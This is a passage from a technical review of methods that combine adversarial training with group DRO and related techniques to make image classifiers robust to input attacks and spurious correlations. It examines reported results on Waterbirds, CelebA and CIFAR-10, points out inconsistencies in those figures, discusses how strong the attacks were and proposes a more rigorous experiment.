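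They also trained on ImageNet-9's Mixed-Same images and tested on Mixed-Rand, which directly measures reliance on backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.6%. With 4,185 test images, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

Xin and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under attack. It could be low, because a network can have large gradients on every image and still have a domain-wise penalty near zero. A network with a low loss when each image gets its own worst perturbation, however, also has a low loss under any shared perturbation within the same budget. Yet ordinary adversarial training did worse than the domain-wise version on coloured MNIST and NICO. Xin and colleagues suggest that perturbing each image separately may damage the features that determine the label.

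### Perturbing the features that vary between environments

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, deliberately try to protect those features. Ordinary Wasserstein training can perturb the bird as freely as the background, and it keeps the old label even if the bird is no longer recognizable. A model trained against large perturbations of every feature can end up unable to make confident predictions.

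Their method, stable adversarial learning, needs data from several environments, such as houses built in different decades. A feature is stable if its relation to the label is the same in all of them. Each feature j has a weight w_j of at least 1, and moving the feature by a distance u costs (w_j × u)², so features with large weights hardly move. The method learns the weights during training by alternating between two stages:

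1. Perturb every example by gradient ascent on its loss minus λ times the cost of the perturbation, and update the model on the perturbed examples.
2. Compute the average loss over the environments plus α times the gap between the worst and the best environment. Then adjust the feature weights to lower this total, by estimating how they affected the perturbations and how the perturbations affected the model.

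If a model relies on an unstable feature, its loss differs between environments, so the second stage favours weights that expose that feature to perturbation. In a linear model, the perturbations act as a penalty on each coefficient divided by its feature's weight. A core feature with a weight of 100 can keep its full coefficient with almost no penalty, while a spurious feature with a weight of 1 receives the full penalty. This removes the incentive, which Moayeri and colleagues found under ℓ2 attacks, to use spurious features.

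*Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows the benefit in a simulated classification task. As the radius grew from 0.01 to 10, the accuracy of ordinary Wasserstein training fell from 76.5% to 36.1%, while the stable version's rose from 79.9% to 82.4%. The ordinary version's average confidence fell to 50.4%, barely above chance. The stable method also had the lowest average error in predicting prices for houses from later periods than the training data, though it did slightly worse than IRM and ordinary Wasserstein training on the earliest houses. In a test on income data, it had the lowest error in almost all of the ten demographic environments.

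The 2020 paper includes one test on images, a version of coloured MNIST in which the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time. Stable adversarial learning scored 57%, IRM 51%, ordinary Wasserstein training 48% and ERM 8.5%. Random guessing would score 50%, and a perfect classifier that ignored colour would score about 80%, because a fifth of the labels are deliberately wrong. Even here, Liu and colleagues perturbed 128 features from a convolutional network rather than pixels. They leave it to future work to learn the features as part of the method.

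Neither paper measures accuracy under attack, and the method may provide less resistance than ordinary adversarial training. It protects the stable features from perturbation during training, but an attacker can still change the pixels that show the bird. Training that rarely perturbs those features does little to make the model's use of them resistant to attack.

### Failures and labels

The methods differ in the failures they address and in the labels they need besides the class:

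| Method | What changes in training | Failure it addresses | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial group DRO | The pixels of each image, and the group weights | Small input attacks, including on rare groups | Group of each image |
| Hierarchical method | The final features, most of all in small groups, and the group weights | New kinds of example within a rare group | Group of each image |
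| Domain-wise adversarial training | All the images in a domain, in the same way | Reliance on cues that a domain's images share | Domain of each image |
| Stable adversarial learning | Mainly the unstable features | Correlations that vary between environments | Environment of each example |

Domain and environment labels are often easier to get than group labels, because they record where an image came from, so nobody has to inspect its background. But they help only if the spurious correlation differs between sources.

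Using the two Waterbirds backgrounds as domains would be a mistake for this reason. In the training set, waterbirds make up 1.6% of the birds on land and 85.2% of those on water. If a classifier predicted these probabilities from the background alone, its errors would cancel within each domain, so both the domain-wise penalty and the IRMv1 penalty would be zero. Two photo collections in which waterbirds appear on land at different rates would make better domains, because no single rule based on the background could match the proportions in both.

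## What the reported results show and how to check them

Chiu and Ma measured their trained networks' average and worst-group accuracy, both with and without an attack. They appear to be the only researchers who have published all four accuracies for ordinary training, adversarial training, group DRO, and adversarial training combined with group DRO on images with labelled spurious attributes. Their results favour the combination, but some of the figures contradict one another.

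### Four methods on three datasets

The table gives the results in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the Batch variant, which attacks every group equally, and the second is for the Group variant, which scales the attack by the group's weight. On CIFAR-10, the groups are the ten classes.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Average | Worst group | Average under attack | Worst group under attack |
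|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2/255 | Ordinary | 97.3 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| | Adversarial | 97.3 | 75.2 | 38.3 | 55.5 |
| | Group DRO | 96.4 / 96.2 | 86.2 / 85.8 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 17.8 / 17.9 |
| | Adversarial group DRO | 96.1 / 96.0 | 86.2 / 89.1 | 32.4 / 33.6 | 60.8 / 64.5 |
| CelebA, 2/255 | Ordinary | 95.8 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 1.6 |
| | Adversarial | 96.0 | 73.0 | 95.1 | 37.7 |
| | Group DRO | 94.8 / 94.8 | 86.6 / 90.8 | 36.1 / 29.4 | 5.5 / 10.2 |
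| | Adversarial group DRO | 95.2 / 95.2 | 86.6 / 86.6 | 95.3 / 93.5 | 83.3 / 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 92.8 | 87.2 | 73.4 | 53.7 |
| | Adversarial | 91.2 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| | Group DRO | 91.9 / 92.3 | 86.5 / 85.0 | 67.3 / 69.9 | 53.6 / 56.0 |
| | Adversarial group DRO | 91.2 / 92.0 | 82.8 / 86.2 | 87.7 / 88.2 | 78.6 / 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 92.1 | 66.1 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
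| | Adversarial | 89.7 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.4 |
| | Group DRO | 89.7 / 89.6 | 78.5 / 78.9 | 31.5 / 31.6 | 19.4 / 14.8 |
| | Adversarial group DRO | 89.6 / 89.6 | 79.3 / 81.5 | 77.2 / 77.7 | 59.8 / 61.3 |

On Waterbirds, the Group variant of adversarial group DRO reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 75.2% for plain adversarial training. Under attack, its worst-group accuracy was also higher, at 64.5% compared with 55.5%, but its average accuracy was lower, at 33.6% compared with 38.3%. Some drop in the average is to be expected, because plain adversarial training directly minimises the average loss under attack.

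On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under attack rose much more, from 37.7% to 83.8%. But adding attacks to group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on unaltered photographs. The combination scored 86.6%, while group DRO alone scored 86.6% in one run and 90.8% in the other.

The CIFAR-10 results depend on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, the Group variant was slightly better than adversarial training on all four measures. Chiu and Ma point out that it halved the drop in average accuracy, from 1.6 points to 0.8. At 8/255, that improvement disappeared, and average accuracy under attack fell from 79.2% to 77.7%. Worst-class accuracy under attack rose by 9.9 points, so the trade-off resembles that of other class-weighting methods.

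### What adversarial training adds with and without group DRO

These results allow two measurements of what adversarial training does: the change from ordinary to adversarial training, and the change from group DRO to adversarial group DRO. If the two aims hindered each other, adversarial training should help less, or do more harm, when group DRO is also in use. The effects, in percentage points, are:

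| Dataset and budget | Worst group, without group DRO | Worst group, with group DRO (Batch / Group) | Worst group under attack, without group DRO | Worst group under attack, with group DRO (Batch / Group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2/255 | +1.7 | 0.0 / +3.3 | +53.3 | +43.0 / +46.6 |
| CelebA, 2/255 | +2.5 | 0.0 / −4.2 | +36.1 | +77.8 / +73.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | −3.2 | −3.7 / +1.2 | +23.3 | +25.0 / +23.2 |
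| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +7.7 | +0.8 / +2.6 | +48.9 | +40.4 / +46.5 |

On unaltered images, adversarial training and group DRO conflict slightly in the Batch variant. In all four rows, adversarial training helped less or hurt more with group DRO than without it. The Group variant shows no consistent pattern.

CelebA is the large exception under attack. Adversarial training alone raised worst-group accuracy there by 36.1 points, and group DRO alone raised it by at most 8.6. Adding both gains to ordinary training's 1.6% gives at most 46.3%, but the combination reached 83.8%. This is the paper's best evidence that the two methods can help each other. A plausible reason is that blond men make up less than 1% of the training data, so the adversarially trained network could misclassify 62% of them under attack and still score 95.1% on average. Group weights make those errors count for more in the training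 loss.

Adversarial training without groups did not lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA. That fits the mixed results Moayeri and colleagues found for ℓ∞ attacks. Chiu and Ma did not test ℓ2 attacks, for which the theory predicts a stronger conflict.

Group DRO without attacks lowered average accuracy under attack on CelebA from 73.0% to 36.1% in one run and 29.4% in the other. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) describes a similar effect in models trained to treat demographic groups more equally. Such training moved the average test example closer to the decision boundary, and errors caused by attacks rose by up to 9% compared with ordinary models. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a review, warns that the groups such training is meant to help can become easier to attack. On CelebA, however, the worst group's accuracy under attack rose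 slightly, so the drop in average accuracy must have come from the other groups.

### Figures that conflict

In every Waterbirds row, the worst group's accuracy under attack is higher than the average, which is impossible if both are measured on the same attacked images. After adversarial training, for example, the worst group's accuracy is 55.5% and the average is 38.3%.

Weighting the test groups doesn't explain an average accuracy below the worst group's, because no choice of weights can produce one. Chiu and Ma must still have weighted the groups in some way, perhaps by their shares of the training data, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) does. Chiu and Ma report an average of 97.3% for their ordinary network, which misclassified 26.5% of its worst group. That group contains at least 642 of the 5,794 test images, so those errors alone would limit an unweighted average to 97.1%.

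Several explanations are possible:

- The two Waterbirds rows may have changed places in the published table. The combination would then have raised average accuracy under attack from 55.5% to 64.5% and lowered worst-group accuracy under attack from 38.3% to 33.6%, which reverses the main result.
- The two measures may come from attacks of different strength. Comparisons between methods on one measure would still be valid.
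- Each figure may come from the epoch that was best for that measure. In that case, no single network had all four accuracies.
- The "worst group" may be the one with the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. It could then score above average under attack while some other group did worse.

The paper doesn't give enough detail to choose between these. If the reported averages are right, the lowest group accuracy under attack is at most 38.3% for adversarial training and 33.6% for the combination, so the 9-point gain on Waterbirds is uncertain.

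Those averages are also strangely low. A classifier that predicted "landbird" for every image would score 77% with the groups weighted as in training, whatever the attack. Adversarial training should be able to do at least as well as a constant prediction, so either training went badly or the averages don't measure what their label suggests.

There is a separate conflict in the CIFAR-10 results. Ordinary training doesn't use the attack budget, so its accuracy on unaltered images should be about the same in the 2/255 and 8/255 experiments. Average accuracy is close (92.8% and 92.1%), but worst-class accuracy is 87.2% in one and 66.1% in the other. Sampling error in the test set is too small to explain this gap, since with 1,000 test images per class the standard error of each worst-class figure is at most 1.5 points.

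The stopping rule could explain the discrepancy. If the "robust metrics" that Chiu and Ma used to choose the epoch include accuracy under attack, the chosen epoch depends on the budget even for an ordinarily trained network, and accuracy on a single class can vary widely between epochs. The two tables could also come from separate runs with different random starting points, or one of them could contain a mistake. The Group variant's 81.5% at 8/255 is 15.4 points better than one figure for ordinary training and 5.7 points worse than the other, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which figure is used as the baseline.

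The Batch and Group variants differ only in how they attack the training images, so without adversarial training they should be the same algorithm. But their worst-group accuracies on CelebA differ by 4.2 points (86.6% and 90.8%). The simplest explanation is that the two runs made different random choices, but they could also have stopped at different epochs or used different settings.

The CelebA figures suggest that blond men were usually the worst group. The test set has 180 of them, so each counts for 0.56 points. Nine of the twelve worst-group figures equal a whole number of men out of 180, if the percentages are cut off after the first decimal. For example, 156 out of 180 is 86.66…%, which would explain why 86.6 appears three times. Neither figure from the second group DRO run fits, so a different group was probably the worst in that run.

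A smaller oddity is that the Batch variant's average accuracy on CelebA rises from 95.2% without an attack to 95.3% with one. Rounding could account for most of the difference, but any real increase means the attack corrected more predictions than it spoiled. That is impossible if the attack leaves an image unchanged whenever it can't make the prediction worse.

### How much could be chance?

If a network's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n images from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

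√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is 2.5 points for 180 images at 87% accuracy and 1.4 points for 642 images at 86%. The next table applies the formula to the main comparisons, using the Group variant's figures. It assumes that the worst group is the one with 642 or 180 test images and that the two networks' errors are independent.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
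|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group: combination minus adversarial training | +13.9 | 2.1 |
| Waterbirds, worst group: combination minus group DRO | +3.3 | 1.8 |
| Waterbirds, worst group: adversarial minus ordinary training | +1.7 | 2.4 |
| Waterbirds, worst group under attack: combination minus adversarial training | +9.0 | 2.7 |
| CelebA, worst group: combination minus group DRO | −4.2 | 3.3 |
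| CelebA, worst group under attack: combination minus adversarial training | +46.1 | 4.5 |

The choice of test images can't explain the combined method's gains over adversarial training. The differences between the combined method and group DRO, in either direction, are within two standard errors.

Training also adds randomness, because the order of the images and the starting weights of any new layers vary between runs. Chiu and Ma report no repeated runs or error bars. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA had a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points between runs, even though only the last layer was trained, using group DRO. If each run has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so a gap of 4.2 points would not be unusual.

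Variation between runs also weakens the case for scaling the attack by the group weight. The Group variant beat the Batch variant by up to 3.4 points in worst-group accuracy and 3.7 points under attack, but the two runs of group DRO without attacks, which should be equivalent, differ by up to 4.2 and 4.7 points on the same measures. The Group variant did better under attack in all four experiments, but if the two variants were equally good, that would still happen by chance one time in sixteen.

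Results differ even more between papers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 69.1 ± 4.7% for ordinary training and 78.6 ± 1.0% for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with group DRO at their best settings. The 12.8-point difference between the two group DRO results is almost as large as the combination's gain over adversarial training, so a new method needs to be compared with baselines from the same experiment.

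### Was the attack strong enough?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and colleagues warn that a poor choice of the attack's step size or number of steps can inflate the measured accuracy.

Gradient-based attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 2 points above the other. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then proportional to 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes none of its predictions and makes it no harder to fool. But the gap is now 200, and that term shrinks by a factor of about 10⁸⁶. Single-precision arithmetic rounds the resulting gradient to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and the network seems to resist it.

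AutoAttack, the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, guards against such failures by running four attacks in turn:

1. PGD with automatic step sizes, which tries to raise the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same procedure with a ratio of score differences in place of the cross-entropy, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction to a chosen class.
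4. Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and needs no gradients.

Each attack runs only on images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four. The tester has no step size to tune.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the attack can lower measured accuracy much more than adding steps to the same attack. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks kept 61.87% accuracy under 10-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, 61.11% under 50-step PGD, and 54.56% under AutoAttack. Across the eight methods compared, the drop from 10-step PGD to AutoAttack ranged from about 5.0 to 7.4 points, so a lead of one or two points under PGD may disappear under a stronger test. For example, *CFA* was 0.34 points ahead of a rival method under 10-step PGD and 0.22 points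 behind it under AutoAttack.

Chiu and Ma describe only the attack they used in training, which takes five steps of 0.01. Their results suggest that it was too weak for testing. At 8/255, they report 79.2% average accuracy under attack for a ResNet-110 with plain adversarial training. The best CIFAR-10 entry on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, when they described it, reached 66.56% at the same budget, with a much wider network and extra training data. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 survey reaches 75.28%. The ordinary network was still 22.3% accurate under Chiu and Ma's attack, while the one that Xu and colleagues tested at this budget got every image wrong.

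A weak attack may favour some methods more than others. If group weighting made the network's gradients less informative, its worst-group accuracy under attack could rise without any gain in robustness. The 46-point gain on CelebA seems too large for this to explain all of it, but only a stronger attack on the same networks could show how much of the gain reflects robustness.

AutoAttack needs a small change for Waterbirds and CelebA. Its second attack divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, but a two-class network has no third score. The plain difference between the two scores works instead, because its gradient doesn't vanish when the scores are scaled up.

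An adaptive attack is designed to break a particular defence. Croce and colleagues cite work that broke several published defences this way, including some whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. Their leaderboard excludes three kinds of network that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust: those with zero gradients, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. A ResNet trained with adversarial group DRO is none of these, so AutoAttack is a reasonable place to start. A further check that needs little extra computation would be to generate perturbations on each of the four trained networks and try them on the other three. If a network makes more errors on perturbations generated on another network than on those generated on itself, the direct attack is failing.

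### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report accuracy under a strong input attack for groups defined by a label and a spurious attribute. The closest recent studies each leave out part of this measurement.

Luo and colleagues try to reduce reliance on backgrounds in adversarial training. Some earlier methods train with inverse adversarial examples, which are images perturbed to make the network more confident in the right answer. Luo and colleagues found that these perturbations shift the network's attention from the object to the background. Their method estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads by comparing a separate classifier's confidence before and after replacing the object with noise. Training then subtracts more of the background's influence where it misleads. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, this method reached 54.56% accuracy,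 compared with 53.10% for an earlier version that always subtracted the background's full contribution.

However, Luo and colleagues tested on CIFAR and ImageNet images without dividing them into groups. Using tinted images, Moayeri and colleagues showed that a network can gain accuracy under attack by relying on a spurious cue that is hard to perturb. An improvement on the usual test images therefore isn't enough to conclude that a network relies less on backgrounds.

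*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) does report results by group on Waterbirds. Its networks learn from images perturbed towards a chosen wrong class and labelled with that class. When the perturbations were plausible changes to the image, worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than with standard training. Networks trained on other kinds of perturbation still focused on the backgrounds. The gain is in accuracy on unaltered images, so it doesn't show whether the networks also resist attacks. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy only on unaltered synthetic data.

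Research on text has the same gap. The main results from Park and colleagues include no adversarial attacks. Their method penalizes the final layer for using the directions in which a class's average features differ between backgrounds or other attributes. Its worst-group accuracy was 74.0% on CivilComments, a set of online comments, compared with 70.6% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it was 76.8% compared with 76.0%.

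Medical studies use similar vocabulary for different methods. *FAST-CAD* (2025) combines group DRO with "adversarial training" to diagnose strokes in twelve demographic groups. The adversary is a second network that tries to infer a patient's age, gender or posture from the learned features, and training makes this harder without perturbing the input. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2026) applies group DRO to CT scans and adds a penalty that keeps the group weights close to equal. Without this penalty, the weights can collapse onto one hard group when the dataset is small and the weights change quickly.

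Research on vision-language models has largely studied the two problems separately. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses the model to infer each image's spurious attribute, and measures worst-group accuracy and the gap between that and overall accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP to resist adversarial images. It notes that "robust finetuning" elsewhere means improving accuracy on new kinds of data, which is unrelated to adversarial robustness.

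Some methods infer the groups because labels for spurious attributes are expensive. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to sort the examples into groups on which the classifier does as badly as possible, then trains the classifier to do better on them. This "adversary" chooses the groups but does not change the inputs. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) examines a security problem with inferred groups, but its attacker poisons the training data. *Just Train Twice*, one of the methods it tests, gives more weight to images that a first network misclassifies, and these could easily include a poisoned image with a wrong label.

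*FairSAM* (2025) cites studies which found that classifiers are easier to attack on some demographic groups than on others, and studies that add fairness constraints to adversarial training. A demographic attribute can also be a spurious feature, as gender is in CelebA, so the methods with fairness constraints would be natural alternatives to adversarial group DRO.

### A test that could settle the question

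A better experiment would train networks with all four methods from the same starting point and on the same data. It would also include a fifth method, adversarial training with equal sampling of the groups and no adaptive weights. Equal sampling alone achieved most of group DRO's gain on Waterbirds, so without the fifth method nobody could tell whether the adaptive weights contribute anything.

Tuning should try the same number of settings for every method. The amount of regularisation is especially important to tune because group DRO barely works without enough of it. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) notes that the right amount of robustness for each group is usually unknown and takes extensive tuning to find. Equal numbers of trials still favour methods whose training steps take more computation, so the experiment should also compare the methods at equal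 computing time. This would let ordinary training and group DRO try more settings.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to check whether combining methods helps. Its training procedure can perturb inputs, soften labels and reweight groups, and the strength of each component can be adjusted or set to zero. The researchers tried every combination of components, using the same set of candidate strengths. They tested the results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When they chose settings on ordinary validation images, the best combination had an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best single method. When they chose settings on images with other types of corruption, the error rates were 14.8% and 16.7%. Changing the validation images therefore made far more difference than combining methods did. The main experiments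 use corruptions and shifted data, not adversarial attacks.

The rule for choosing the stopping epoch should therefore be fixed in advance and be the same for every method. One option is to pick the epoch with the highest sum of worst-group accuracy and worst-group accuracy under attack on the validation set. All four accuracies must then come from the same saved network.

If the standard deviation between runs with different seeds is 2.7 points, seven runs of each method would give the difference between their averages a standard error of 1.4 points, small enough to detect a true gap of about 3 points. Researchers should also report failed runs. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* leaves 33 of its 200 runs out of the main analysis because their worst-group accuracy was too low, but it lists them and repeats the analysis with them included.

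Saving the result for every image makes comparisons more precise, because only images on which two networks disagree affect the difference. Suppose that among 180 blond men, only the first network is right on eight and only the second is right on four. Their accuracies differ by 2.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 3.5.

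More test images would help further. CelebA's three splits contain 1,749 images of blond men in total. Dividing the whole dataset into several parts and testing on each in turn would use all of them, and at 87% accuracy the standard error would fall to 0.8 points. All photographs of one celebrity must stay in the same part. The Waterbirds experiment should use corrected species labels.

**Attacks.** The test should report each group's accuracy under AutoAttack, modified for two-class problems, and under perturbations made against the other networks. It should use several budgets for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The budgets for the two norms could be matched by choosing those that give adversarially trained networks similar accuracy on unaltered images, as in the ImageNet networks that Moayeri and colleagues studied. The linear theory predicts that ℓ2 training without groups will lower worst-group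 accuracy more than ℓ∞ training does, and that balancing the groups will remove the difference.

Readers can also check the attack itself by running it with an ℓ∞ budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so it misclassifies every image of the other class, and worst-group accuracy under attack must be zero. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is failing to find perturbations that exist.

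Comparing methods at only one setting each can be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that adversarial training has a worst-group accuracy of 75% without an attack and 55% under attack, while the combination scores 80% and 50%. Neither is better on both measures. But if adversarial training with a smaller budget scored 82% and 50%, the combination would have no advantage at that level of resistance. Training each method at several budgets and plotting worst-group accuracy without an attack against worst-group accuracy under attack would show whether this is the case.

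The emphasis on the worst group can vary too. Hanselle and colleagues combine the group losses ℓ_g, weighted by the groups' shares p_g, into

τ × ln( sum over groups of p_g × exp(ℓ_g / τ) )

When τ is large, the formula gives roughly the average loss, and as τ approaches zero, it approaches the loss of the worst group. For example, suppose a group with 5% of the data has a loss of 1.0 and the rest has a loss of 0.2. The average is 0.24, and the formula gives 0.26 at τ = 1, 0.70 at τ = 0.1 and 0.97 at τ = 0.01. Varying τ and the attack budget together would produce a range of networks between ordinary training and the full joint objective.

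The combination would clearly succeed if one of these networks met three conditions. Within the margin of error, it would have to match group DRO's worst-group accuracy and adversarial training's average accuracy under attack, and it would also have to beat both methods on worst-group accuracy under attack. In Chiu and Ma's results for the Group variant, only the CIFAR-10 experiment at 2/255 meets all three conditions without allowing for error, and the groups in that experiment are classes.
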